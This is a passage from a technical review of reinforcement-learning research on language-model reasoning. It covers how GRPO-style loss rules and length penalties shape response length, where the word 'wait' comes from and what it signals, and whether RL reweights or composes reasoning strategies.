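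Responses still grew under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that the accuracy reward also lengthens them. The reward was the same under GRPO, so it cannot explain the extra growth there, but the division by length may not explain all of it either. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that almost all or almost none of the rollouts solve, and these questions may differ from others in typical response length. A clean test would remove each division separately.

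How far the bias applies to R1-Zero is also uncertain. The original GRPO formula divides by length, but the version printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and does not divide by length. If DeepSeek's code followed the printed formula, the bias cannot explain R1-Zero's growth. However, code does not always match the formula. PPO's formula does not divide by length either, yet Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined did. One of these was the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so that project's longer responses are not evidence that responses grow without the bias.

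### Same reward, different training procedure

Liu, Yin and colleagues kept the data and rewards the same and changed only the loss. GRPO lengthened the responses of their image-and-text model, and GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) shortened them. GSPO compares the new and old probabilities of each whole response and leaves the response out of the update if its probability has changed too much. In practice it leaves out more wrong responses than correct ones, so the correct ones dominate the update, and the division by length favours the short ones among them.

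Multiplying each response's loss by its length cancels GSPO's division by length, and this made responses grow faster. Liu, Chen and colleagues had slowed growth by removing the same division from GRPO. The two results are compatible if wrong answers influenced length more than correct answers did in the GRPO run, and less in the GSPO run.

Answer length moved in opposite directions under GRPO and GSPO, although both runs used the same reward terms. No reward term can explain that difference, so a trait can come from the optimiser alone. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise attributes GRPO's length distortion to its normalisation and averaging rules, not to verifiable rewards.

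Even the batch size can reverse the trend towards longer answers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained a small Qwen3 base model by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time and updating on 32 prompts at a time. The later updates in each round therefore used responses from an outdated version of the model. Response length and test scores both fell. When the researchers set both numbers to 64, length rose throughout training and scores remained stable. Someone who saw only the first run might have concluded that the accuracy reward favoured shorter answers.

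Another way to remove GRPO's division is to average over all the tokens in the group, so that each token counts equally. DAPO does this, and Mistral adopted the rule for *Magistral* to avoid a length bias. If the division were the main cause of growth, this rule should produce shorter responses. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, without reliably higher accuracy. The paper argues that the model extends its output to collect more reward, but the reward is for the whole response, so extra tokens earn nothing by themselves. A better explanation is the covariance rule, under which token averaging lengthens responses when the correct ones are longer. DAPO also changes GRPO's clipping and its selection of questions, so the difference may not come from the averaging.

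*Ring-Zero* also attributes longer answers to token averaging. Its model wrote longer and longer responses to simple questions that it had solved on its first attempt, which the paper calls "length inertia". The paper supports this explanation by comparing response limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which tests the effect of the limit rather than the effect of averaging the loss over tokens.

In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied only the averaging rule. They point out that token averaging has its own bias. If wrong answers are longer, they contain more of the tokens and outweigh the correct answers in the update. Their alternative averages the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

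| Model and training set | Average within each response | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.46% | 33.64% | 34.24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.72% | 32.92% | 33.19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.81% | 43.60% | 46.95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.14% | 43.49% | 46.40% |

GRPO's original rule beats token averaging in three of the four settings, but token averaging does better in three of the four when the runs are compared at their best checkpoints. Most of these gaps are small, and they are not evidence that the length bias reliably lowers accuracy.

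The bias probably matters most for models whose responses vary widely in length. In Nohara and colleagues' runs, GRPO's rule left wrong answers much longer than correct ones on the small Qwen3 base model, and training was unstable, whereas training on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model was stable. At the start of training, the standard deviation of response length for a single prompt was 110% of the mean on the Qwen3 model and 45% on the distilled one. Dividing by length creates larger differences in weight when lengths vary more.

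### Penalising length near the limit

A soft length penalty discourages the model from reaching the length limit. In *Magistral*, the penalty is zero until a response nears the limit, then rises steadily to 0.1, so a correct answer at the limit still receives a much higher reward than a short wrong one. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a penalty of up to 0.3. Their text models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the penalty began 4,096 tokens before it, so a response of 28,672 tokens lost no reward and one of 30,720 lost 0.15.

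Such a penalty has no direct effect on a question if all its rollouts finish early. When rollouts run longer, it favours reaching an answer before the cutoff over starting another line of reasoning. If every rollout is wrong, it also favours the shorter ones. Neither team reports a run without the penalty, so how much it contributes to the final response length is unknown.

The hard cap can have a similar effect without being a reward term, which may be why R1-Zero's responses lengthened abruptly when DeepSeek doubled the cap.

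*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) varied the length term. Its full reward, which scores responses against a changing list of criteria and penalises length, kept response length stable. Without the penalty, length grew uncontrollably, so the penalty was restraining growth that the rest of the reward encouraged. Under plain GRPO with an outcome-only reward, responses shrank almost to nothing. This shows that GRPO's loss does not always lengthen responses, and the model could apparently earn the reward on these audio questions with very little reasoning.

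A reward term that does not measure length can also affect it. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Responses quickly became shorter when only the answer was rewarded, but stayed about as long as the base model's when a format reward was added. Final accuracy was similar in the two runs. Nearly all responses in the format-reward run contained Python code, compared with 35.1% for the base model, but the model did not work through the code to find its answer.

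### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Penalising every long response risks teaching a model to give up early. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, pay a brevity bonus only for correct answers. For a correct response of length L, the bonus is

δ + α(1 − δ) × (longest − L) ÷ (longest − shortest),

where "longest" and "shortest" are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct responses to the same question. The constant δ is a minimum bonus and α controls how quickly the bonus falls with length. A wrong answer gets no bonus. With α at 1 and δ at 0.2, for example, the shortest correct response gets 1 and the longest gets 0.2.

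When every rollout solves a question, they all get the same accuracy reward, but the bonus still favours the shorter solutions. The bonus can therefore directly counteract growth in answer length on easy questions. If only one rollout is correct, there is no other correct solution to compare it with, so the bonus just adds to the reward for being correct.

Before training, Han and colleagues tested how much of the reasoning was necessary. They cut off a distilled 7-billion-parameter model partway through its reasoning on MATH500 problems and prompted it to answer. With the first 75% of the reasoning, it still solved over 90% of the problems that it had solved with the full text. With the first 50%, it solved about three quarters of them, and with the first 25%, nearly half. Cutting the reasoning short also corrected some wrong answers. The loss from halving the reasoning is considerable,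 though Han and colleagues conclude that later steps contribute little.

During training, they also cut some of the model's rollouts short, added an instruction to answer, and included the results in the update. They did this because the model rarely wrote short responses, so a bonus alone would have had little to reinforce. On the Olympiad benchmark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 46.3% shorter and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. The method teaches the model to stop once it has enough to answer, but the shortened rollouts may have contributed as much as the bonus.

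Nohara and colleagues ran a cleaner test by varying the strength of several length penalties in otherwise matched runs. Accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens under its best penalty, compared with 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens and no penalty. That penalty reduces the reward for each token, and does so more strongly on questions that the model often solves. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

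Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that longer reasoning made the most common answer correct more often. But individual samples also differed from that answer more often, which eventually outweighed the benefit. Longer responses can therefore reflect better reasoning even when a single attempt is less likely to succeed.

Nohara and colleagues tried to keep responses short without a length penalty. Following a published method, they sampled 16 responses per question and trained on only the shortest eight, but responses still grew longer, particularly late in training. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers, so training never penalised the model for them.

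## Where does the word "wait" come from?

*DeepSeek-R1* made the word "wait" the best-known sign that a reasoning model is going back over a step. An intermediate version of R1-Zero was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again from the first line. DeepSeek called this the model's "aha moment" and took it as evidence that RL, with the right incentives, produces problem-solving strategies that nobody taught the model.

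DeepSeek supported the claim by counting words during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The length cap doubled at about the same time, which may have contributed to the spikes.

The wider count of ten reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, but Kou and colleagues note that it is not adjusted for response length. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the same 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and its base model, and R1-Zero's correct answers were eight times as long (4,965 characters against 621). If responses grew that much in training, the ten words together became no more common per page, although "wait" itself probably did.

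Liu, Chen and colleagues also found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses showed self-reflection according to both a keyword search and a language model judge. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it produced too many false positives. Even the stricter phrases produced some, such as a "check again" that was an instruction to try the next number. Their count therefore shows that base models sometimes reconsider their work, but the evidence that V3-Base writes "wait" comes from individual examples.

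These findings are compatible with DeepSeek's, since a base model could use "wait" occasionally and RL could make it common. They don't show whether RL can produce the word in a model that hardly ever uses it.

### Counting the word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues addressed that question in October 2026 by comparing the outputs of 120 released or final models with what is known of their training. They sampled several answers to each problem, mainly from the MATH-500 test, counted every spelling of "wait", and divided the count by the number of tokens. They treated the word as absent below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, which is one "wait" in every 25 answers if answers average 800 tokens.

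| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training, from a base that already used the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL, from a model that already used the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

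The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the runs, and "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18.

The most direct comparison is between two models built from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by zero-RL, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, solved 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per thousand tokens. A model can therefore reach about the same accuracy with or without the word.

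The median gain in accuracy overstates how much these models learned. Qwen2.5-32B solved 10.8% of the problems under Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt template but 50.4% under *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s, so part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 81-point gain only makes up for accuracy lost to the template.

The count of 17 out of 18 doesn't depend much on the counting rules. Kou and colleagues excluded a released run if they could not reproduce at least half of its published accuracy or if too many of its responses hit the length limit. They added this rule after seeing low accuracy in some early evaluations, but without it the count would be 22 out of 23. With a stricter threshold of 0.02, the count is 15 out of 17.

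The figure of 13 out of 14 depends on the threshold, which the study gives as 0.5 in one place and 0.05 in another. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, writes "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, so all 14 models would count under the lower threshold. That model tends to open its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

A model can learn the word from fine-tuning without being rewarded for it. But many of the reasoning traces used for fine-tuning came from R1 or similar models, which had themselves gone through RL, so the word's origin in those models still needs explaining. Kou and colleagues' results make it less likely that RL created R1-Zero's "wait" from nothing. However, they did not test RL on a model as large as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and their results don't show what happened in the run that started the dispute.

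### The run that did pick up the word

General-Reasoner, a zero-RL recipe applied to Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only exception among the 18. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly at the start of a sentence that corrected an earlier step. When Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, the trained model's rate stayed between 0.14 and 0.37.

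They suggest that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. Whether that stage contained reasoning traces is unknown. The base rate fits this explanation. At 800 tokens per answer, one occurrence in 434,190 tokens is about one answer in 540, so a batch of 512 rollouts would contain the word about once, which gives RL something to reinforce. If so, General-Reasoner greatly amplified a habit that was already present but very rare.

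However, a base model's occasional use of "wait" isn't enough by itself for RL to make the word common. Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO recipe on the same base with a different prompt, and the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell back to 0.03. General-Reasoner's recipe raised the rate from zero to 0.04 on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, a real rise but just below the threshold. Several of the Qwen2.5 bases also wrote the word very occasionally, and RL didn't make it common in any of them.

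### Following Olmo 3 from pretraining to RL

Because the developers of Olmo 3 released checkpoints from every stage, Kou and colleagues could see when the word arrived in the 7-billion-parameter model.

| After | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Final stage before RL (the base model) | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| The released RL-Zero recipe | 84.9% | 12.68 |

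The hundredfold jump came during mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. The comparison shows when the jump happened but not which documents caused it, and mid-training also changed much else. Repeating mid-training without the traces would directly test whether they were responsible, but nobody has reported doing so.

RL then multiplied the frequency of "wait" by about two and a half. The rate peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 and had fallen to about 12 by the final checkpoint. The increase was largest on easy problems. The rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the AIME 2024 competition problems. If the model wrote "wait" only when it had found a mistake, we would expect a smaller increase on easy problems, since it makes fewer mistakes on them.

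The model also used the word differently after RL. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, and sentences that opened with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved both before and after RL, it used the word 10 times before and 36 times after, in answers of similar length. The base model used the word to question a result, while the trained model also used it before restating values that were already correct.

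The size of the increase depends heavily on how researchers sample from the model. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. Comparisons are therefore reliable only between models sampled the same way.

RL had a much smaller effect on versions of Olmo 3 that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The rate rose from 3.86 to 4.52 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 4.52 to 4.23 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

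### Same base, same kind of reward, different result

Kou and colleagues also trained the Olmo 3 base with their own GRPO recipe for 400 steps, once with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model and once without. The table shows how often each model wrote "wait" at step 400, as a multiple of the base model's rate.

| Recipe | All responses | Finished responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Released RL-Zero | 1.58 | 1.70 |
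| Own GRPO, small drift penalty | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Own GRPO, no drift penalty | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Both recipes reward correct answers to mathematics problems, so the accuracy reward cannot by itself explain why one multiplied the use of "wait" and the other didn't. Kou and colleagues do not settle the cause. The drift penalty is an unlikely explanation, because restoring it made little difference and such a penalty pulls a model back towards the base model's rate.

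The training questions and the cap on response length are more plausible explanations. Harder questions give a model more errors to catch, which would strengthen the covariance between "wait" and a correct answer. A low cap would weaken it, because answers in which the model repeatedly reconsiders are long and more likely to be cut off. The rule for averaging over tokens could matter too. The cause could also be chance, because the released model comes from a single training run.

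In another experiment, training with an accuracy reward removed the word. The researchers took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly ever writes "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with the word. It then wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model never wrote the word in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The researchers had predicted that RL would make the word more frequent.

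"Wait" also vanished when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. This is evidence that RL had not merely favoured short answers, a concern because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the original limit and so earned no reward. In a parallel run with "Next," in place of "Wait,", the substitute fell to 12% of its earlier rate, so RL discouraged even a neutral opener, though less completely. Most likely, RL removed "wait" because the model had learned it as a way to start a sentence and not as part of catching mistakes, so the word used tokens without making correct answers more likely.

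Whether an accuracy reward makes "wait" more or less common therefore depends on what the word does in the particular model. Removing the accuracy reward from Olmo 3's released recipe might well make "wait" less common, but a developer could not expect the same result with another recipe or base model.

### Does "wait" still signal an error?

A word that becomes much more frequent may lose its meaning, a process linguists call bleaching. Kou and colleagues predicted that this would happen to "wait" under RL. To test this, they took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a revision marker within two sentences.

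The hit rate is how often the marker follows an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it follows correct steps. Signal detection theory combines them into two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates wrong steps from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the model is to use the marker at all, and a lower value means that it does so more readily. For "wait" alone, the results for Olmo 3 were:

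| | Base model | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The prediction failed. The trained model wrote "wait" more readily, even after correct steps, but its use distinguished errors from correct steps better than before. The wider set of markers, including "hmm" and "actually", showed the same pattern, with d′ rising from 0.57 to 1.09.

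Even in the trained model, "wait" is an unreliable sign of a mistake. If one step in 20 contains an error, the rates in the table imply that about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" follow an error, compared with about 13% of the trained model's. The word is better evidence of an error after training, but most uses would still follow correct steps because those are so much more common.

The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers planted, and models may respond differently to their own mistakes. The change also did not appear in every form of RL. In the versions of Olmo 3 that had already been fine-tuned, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

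### The word and the act of revising

A model revises its reasoning when it changes an earlier value, rejects an earlier statement or restarts a derivation. It can do this without writing "wait", and it can write "wait" and then carry on as before. Researchers often use another language model to decide which sentences are revisions, because there are too many sentences for people to label.

Kou and colleagues checked two such judges against a panel of trained annotators, who labelled 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base and a late RL-Zero checkpoint without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise something.

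| Labeller | Base model | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |

One judge followed the human trend and the other reversed it, because it found revisions in the base model's text that the panel did not. The two judges looked almost equally reliable on individual sentences, where agreement with the panel was 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.64 for the Qwen judge (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A judge with a respectable agreement score can therefore still get the direction of a trend wrong, especially when it makes more mistakes on one model's text than on the other's.

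If the panel is right, RL made Olmo 3 revise more often, and the rate of revision rose by a larger factor than the use of "wait". But with only 60 sentences, the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. An attempt to show that the word causes revision was inconclusive. The judge found more revisions after "Wait," was inserted following a correct step than after "Next," was, even in Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes "wait" on its own. But the judge missed about three quarters of the revisions that humans identified in these texts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

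The evidence is thus much stronger on the origin of the word "wait" than on the origin of revising itself. The 17 zero-RL runs show that accuracy can rise a great deal without "wait", but not that the models never revised. In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait", and almost every marker at the start of a sentence was "however". All of these counts would miss a model that replaced a wrong number without marking the change.

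### Learning when to revise

Revising also helps only if the model changes wrong answers and leaves correct ones alone. For each question that had prompted some self-reflection, Liu, Chen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the self-reflective responses were no more accurate. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain this, because each response was compared only with others to the same question.

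In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that RL mainly improves a model's judgement about when to revise. They treat a response as a series of attempts. In the sampling stage, the model writes some reasoning and a candidate answer. In the decision stage, it either stops or tries again. One network does both, so the split is only a tool for analysis.

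A simplified calculation shows why the decision matters. Let s be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the model accepts a correct answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If attempts are independent and the model can keep trying,

final accuracy = sa ÷ [sa + (1 − s)b].

| Invented model | s | a | b | Final accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts its first answer | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
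| Tries again at random | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Tries again mostly when wrong | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 1.7 |

The second model would fill its answers with "let me recheck", making them longer without improving them. The third solves 50% more problems than the first, although its individual attempts are no better.

Zhao and colleagues argue that an accuracy reward can teach this judgement because it scores the whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its attempts and its decisions, and the same advantage multiplies both parts. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model instead adds up over tokens. An attempt may contain hundreds of tokens and a decision only one or a few, so the penalty keeps the attempts close to the starting model and leaves the decisions relatively free. They argue that imitating examples resembles such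 a penalty without the reward, which is why fine-tuned models learn to write reflective phrases but not to correct themselves.

Zhao and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who varied how many corrections the fine-tuning examples contained and found that the rate at which models changed a wrong answer to a right one stayed at 3% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues also tested their account on arithmetic problems. They found that RL improved the decisions more than the attempts, and that the better decisions accounted for most of RL's advantage over fine-tuning. On problems unlike those in training, the quality of the attempts was the main limit.

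The mathematics doesn't fully explain that result, because the tokens in the attempts also outnumber the decision tokens in the update from the reward. Giving both the same advantage is therefore no reason to expect the decisions to improve more. The injected-error test also makes the contrast with fine-tuning less clear. Before any RL, the fine-tuned and preference-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 already had a d′ of 0.82 for revision markers, higher than the base model's 0.57. It did produce reflective phrases in response to errors, although the test doesn't show whether it then fixed them.

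The arithmetic experiments also rely on wording. Zhao and colleagues identified decisions to try again by phrases such as "Let me recompute" and "I made a mistake", followed by a new attempt. If a model had been correcting itself silently and then began to announce its corrections, it would therefore appear to have become better at deciding when to revise.

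## Can reward build a strategy the base model lacked?

Zero-RL rarely made "wait" common in a model whose base did not already write it. Researchers disagree about whether the same limit applies to strategies, meaning ways of getting from a problem to an answer. One view is that RL only reweights the solutions that the base model occasionally produces, making some more frequent and others rarer. The opposing view is that RL can also compose the base model's separate skills into procedures that the base model would hardly ever produce.

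If the base model already has a strategy, the reward can only explain how often it appears. If RL assembled the strategy, the reward also partly explains why it exists.

### What pass@k can show

Much of the evidence for reweighting comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

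A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. So if a base model matches its RL-trained version at large k, it could already solve about as many problems, only unreliably.

A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, since its true success rate could be as high as 0.3%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The relevant test is whether the model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts.

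A correct answer may also be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Pass@k measures only whether the model reaches a correct answer, and the base model may do so with a different strategy from the trained model's. Finding out whether the base model already had a particular behaviour requires reading its responses.

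### The case for reweighting

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their zero-RL versions, including the models from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which were rewarded only for correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Programming showed a similar pattern, even though guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

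A base model can overtake its RL-trained version as the number of attempts grows because training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the correct responses to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The 29 problems that Du and colleagues' model could already solve within 64 samples are consistent with this. By contrast, a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs stayed well above its base as k grew, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can add solutions.

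Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's responses about the same probability per token as its own most probable responses. They conclude that the base model already contained all of the trained model's reasoning paths. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from two AIME problems. An average over a long response can also hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely choose.

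Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided undisclosed pretraining data by training models from scratch on public data. The training mixtures included three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are computer programs in two different styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. They then applied RL with an accuracy reward on GSM8K problems.

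A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to one format within a single pass over the training questions, and most of its gain in accuracy came at the same time. The format that took over was usually the one with the highest accuracy before RL, as the covariance rule predicts. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, and ended up using TinyGSM's. But a model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, with similar starting proportions, settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, and its final accuracy was lower.

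Model size also affected which format took over during RL. After pretraining on all three sets, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM's format, while a one-billion-parameter model converged on prose, its rarest format at the start. The reward was the same in every run. RL explains why one format took over, but which one did depended on the pretraining mixture and model size.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled the strategies themselves. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, with invented symbols for the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. Working forward through the operations suits evaluation, and working backward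 from the result suits inversion.

They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two, all for problems with two to five operations. They then applied RL with an accuracy reward. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations, averaged over three seeds.

| Fine-tuning examples | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
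|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

RL did not give the single-strategy models the strategy they lacked. The forward-only model's accuracy stayed at 11% on inversion problems, and the backward-only model's stayed at 12% on evaluation problems. The model with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to match the strategy to the problem. RL also improved strategies that a model already had if the training problems were hard enough, raising the backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems from 38.9% to 96.0%.

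Krishnamurthy and colleagues also chained several problems together. RL extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts if the fine-tuning examples had included two-part chains, but otherwise it had no effect. The researchers point out that this conflicts with an experiment by Yuan et al. (2025), in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL for at most 1,000 steps and penalised drift from the starting model, so their runs may have been too short or too restricted for a new strategy to develop.

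### A task in which researchers can check every step

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make the case for composition. In their task, each letter of a 20-letter alphabet can expand into one or more fixed strings. Each string belongs to only one letter, so it can also contract back into that letter. In their example grammar, a can expand into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. The word ndiq therefore contracts to a in three steps:

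ndiq → qiq → qs → a.

The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. During RL, they gave the model a long word and up to 256 tokens to contract it to the letter they had built it from. The reward was 1 if the steps followed on from one another and ended with the right letter, even if some steps broke the grammar. Otherwise, it was 0.

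At difficulty 1, a solution that makes one contraction at a time fits within the limit. Each further level adds one contraction, so the model has to take shortcuts to stay within the limit. A macro shortcut performs successive contractions in one step, such as qiq → a. A parallel shortcut performs independent contractions together, such as ndiq → qs. Pretraining contained neither kind.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels with only 16 attempts, although its training problems went no higher than difficulty 3. Early in training, it mostly improved at single contractions. Macro shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration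 12,500, and parallel shortcuts came later. By the end, most of its macro shortcuts were reused from earlier checkpoints rather than new ones found by luck.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples the model's responses to the same problems, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. RFT improved faster at first but levelled off, and GRPO overtook it. The RFT model tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar.

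The researchers attribute the difference to the failed rollouts, which GRPO learns from and RFT discards. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. By the covariance rule, GRPO discourages the step because it appears more often in failures. RFT learns the step because it trains only on the successes, half of which contain it. Whether the same reward produces a valid strategy or a bad habit can therefore depend on the training method.

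Pretraining also mattered. When the researchers made contractions less likely in the pretraining chains, RL never reliably produced shortcuts. They then pretrained another model on data with about as many contractions as a successful model's data, but with fewer in a row. That model did little better than the one trained on few contractions. Besides seeing each contraction, the base model needed practice in carrying out several in succession.

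These results are compatible with each RL update only reweighting what the current model does. Suppose a solution needs two independent habits, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The base model would combine them once in a million responses. If easier problems reward the first habit alone, RL can make it almost certain. The combination then appears about once in 1,000 responses, which is often enough to reinforce. Thousands of small reweightings can therefore produce a procedure that nobody would find by sampling the base model.

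The token limit complicates the comparison with pass@k studies. The pretrained model had no room for a long solution to the hardest problems, so its score of zero partly reflects the limit. RL produced a shorter procedure, which is a new strategy, but the pretrained model might have solved the same problems with a higher limit.

### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. Then they applied GRPO with an accuracy reward and a limit of 128 tokens.

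The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits for which a gate-by-gate solution fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved longer circuits, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut that removed several gates at once.

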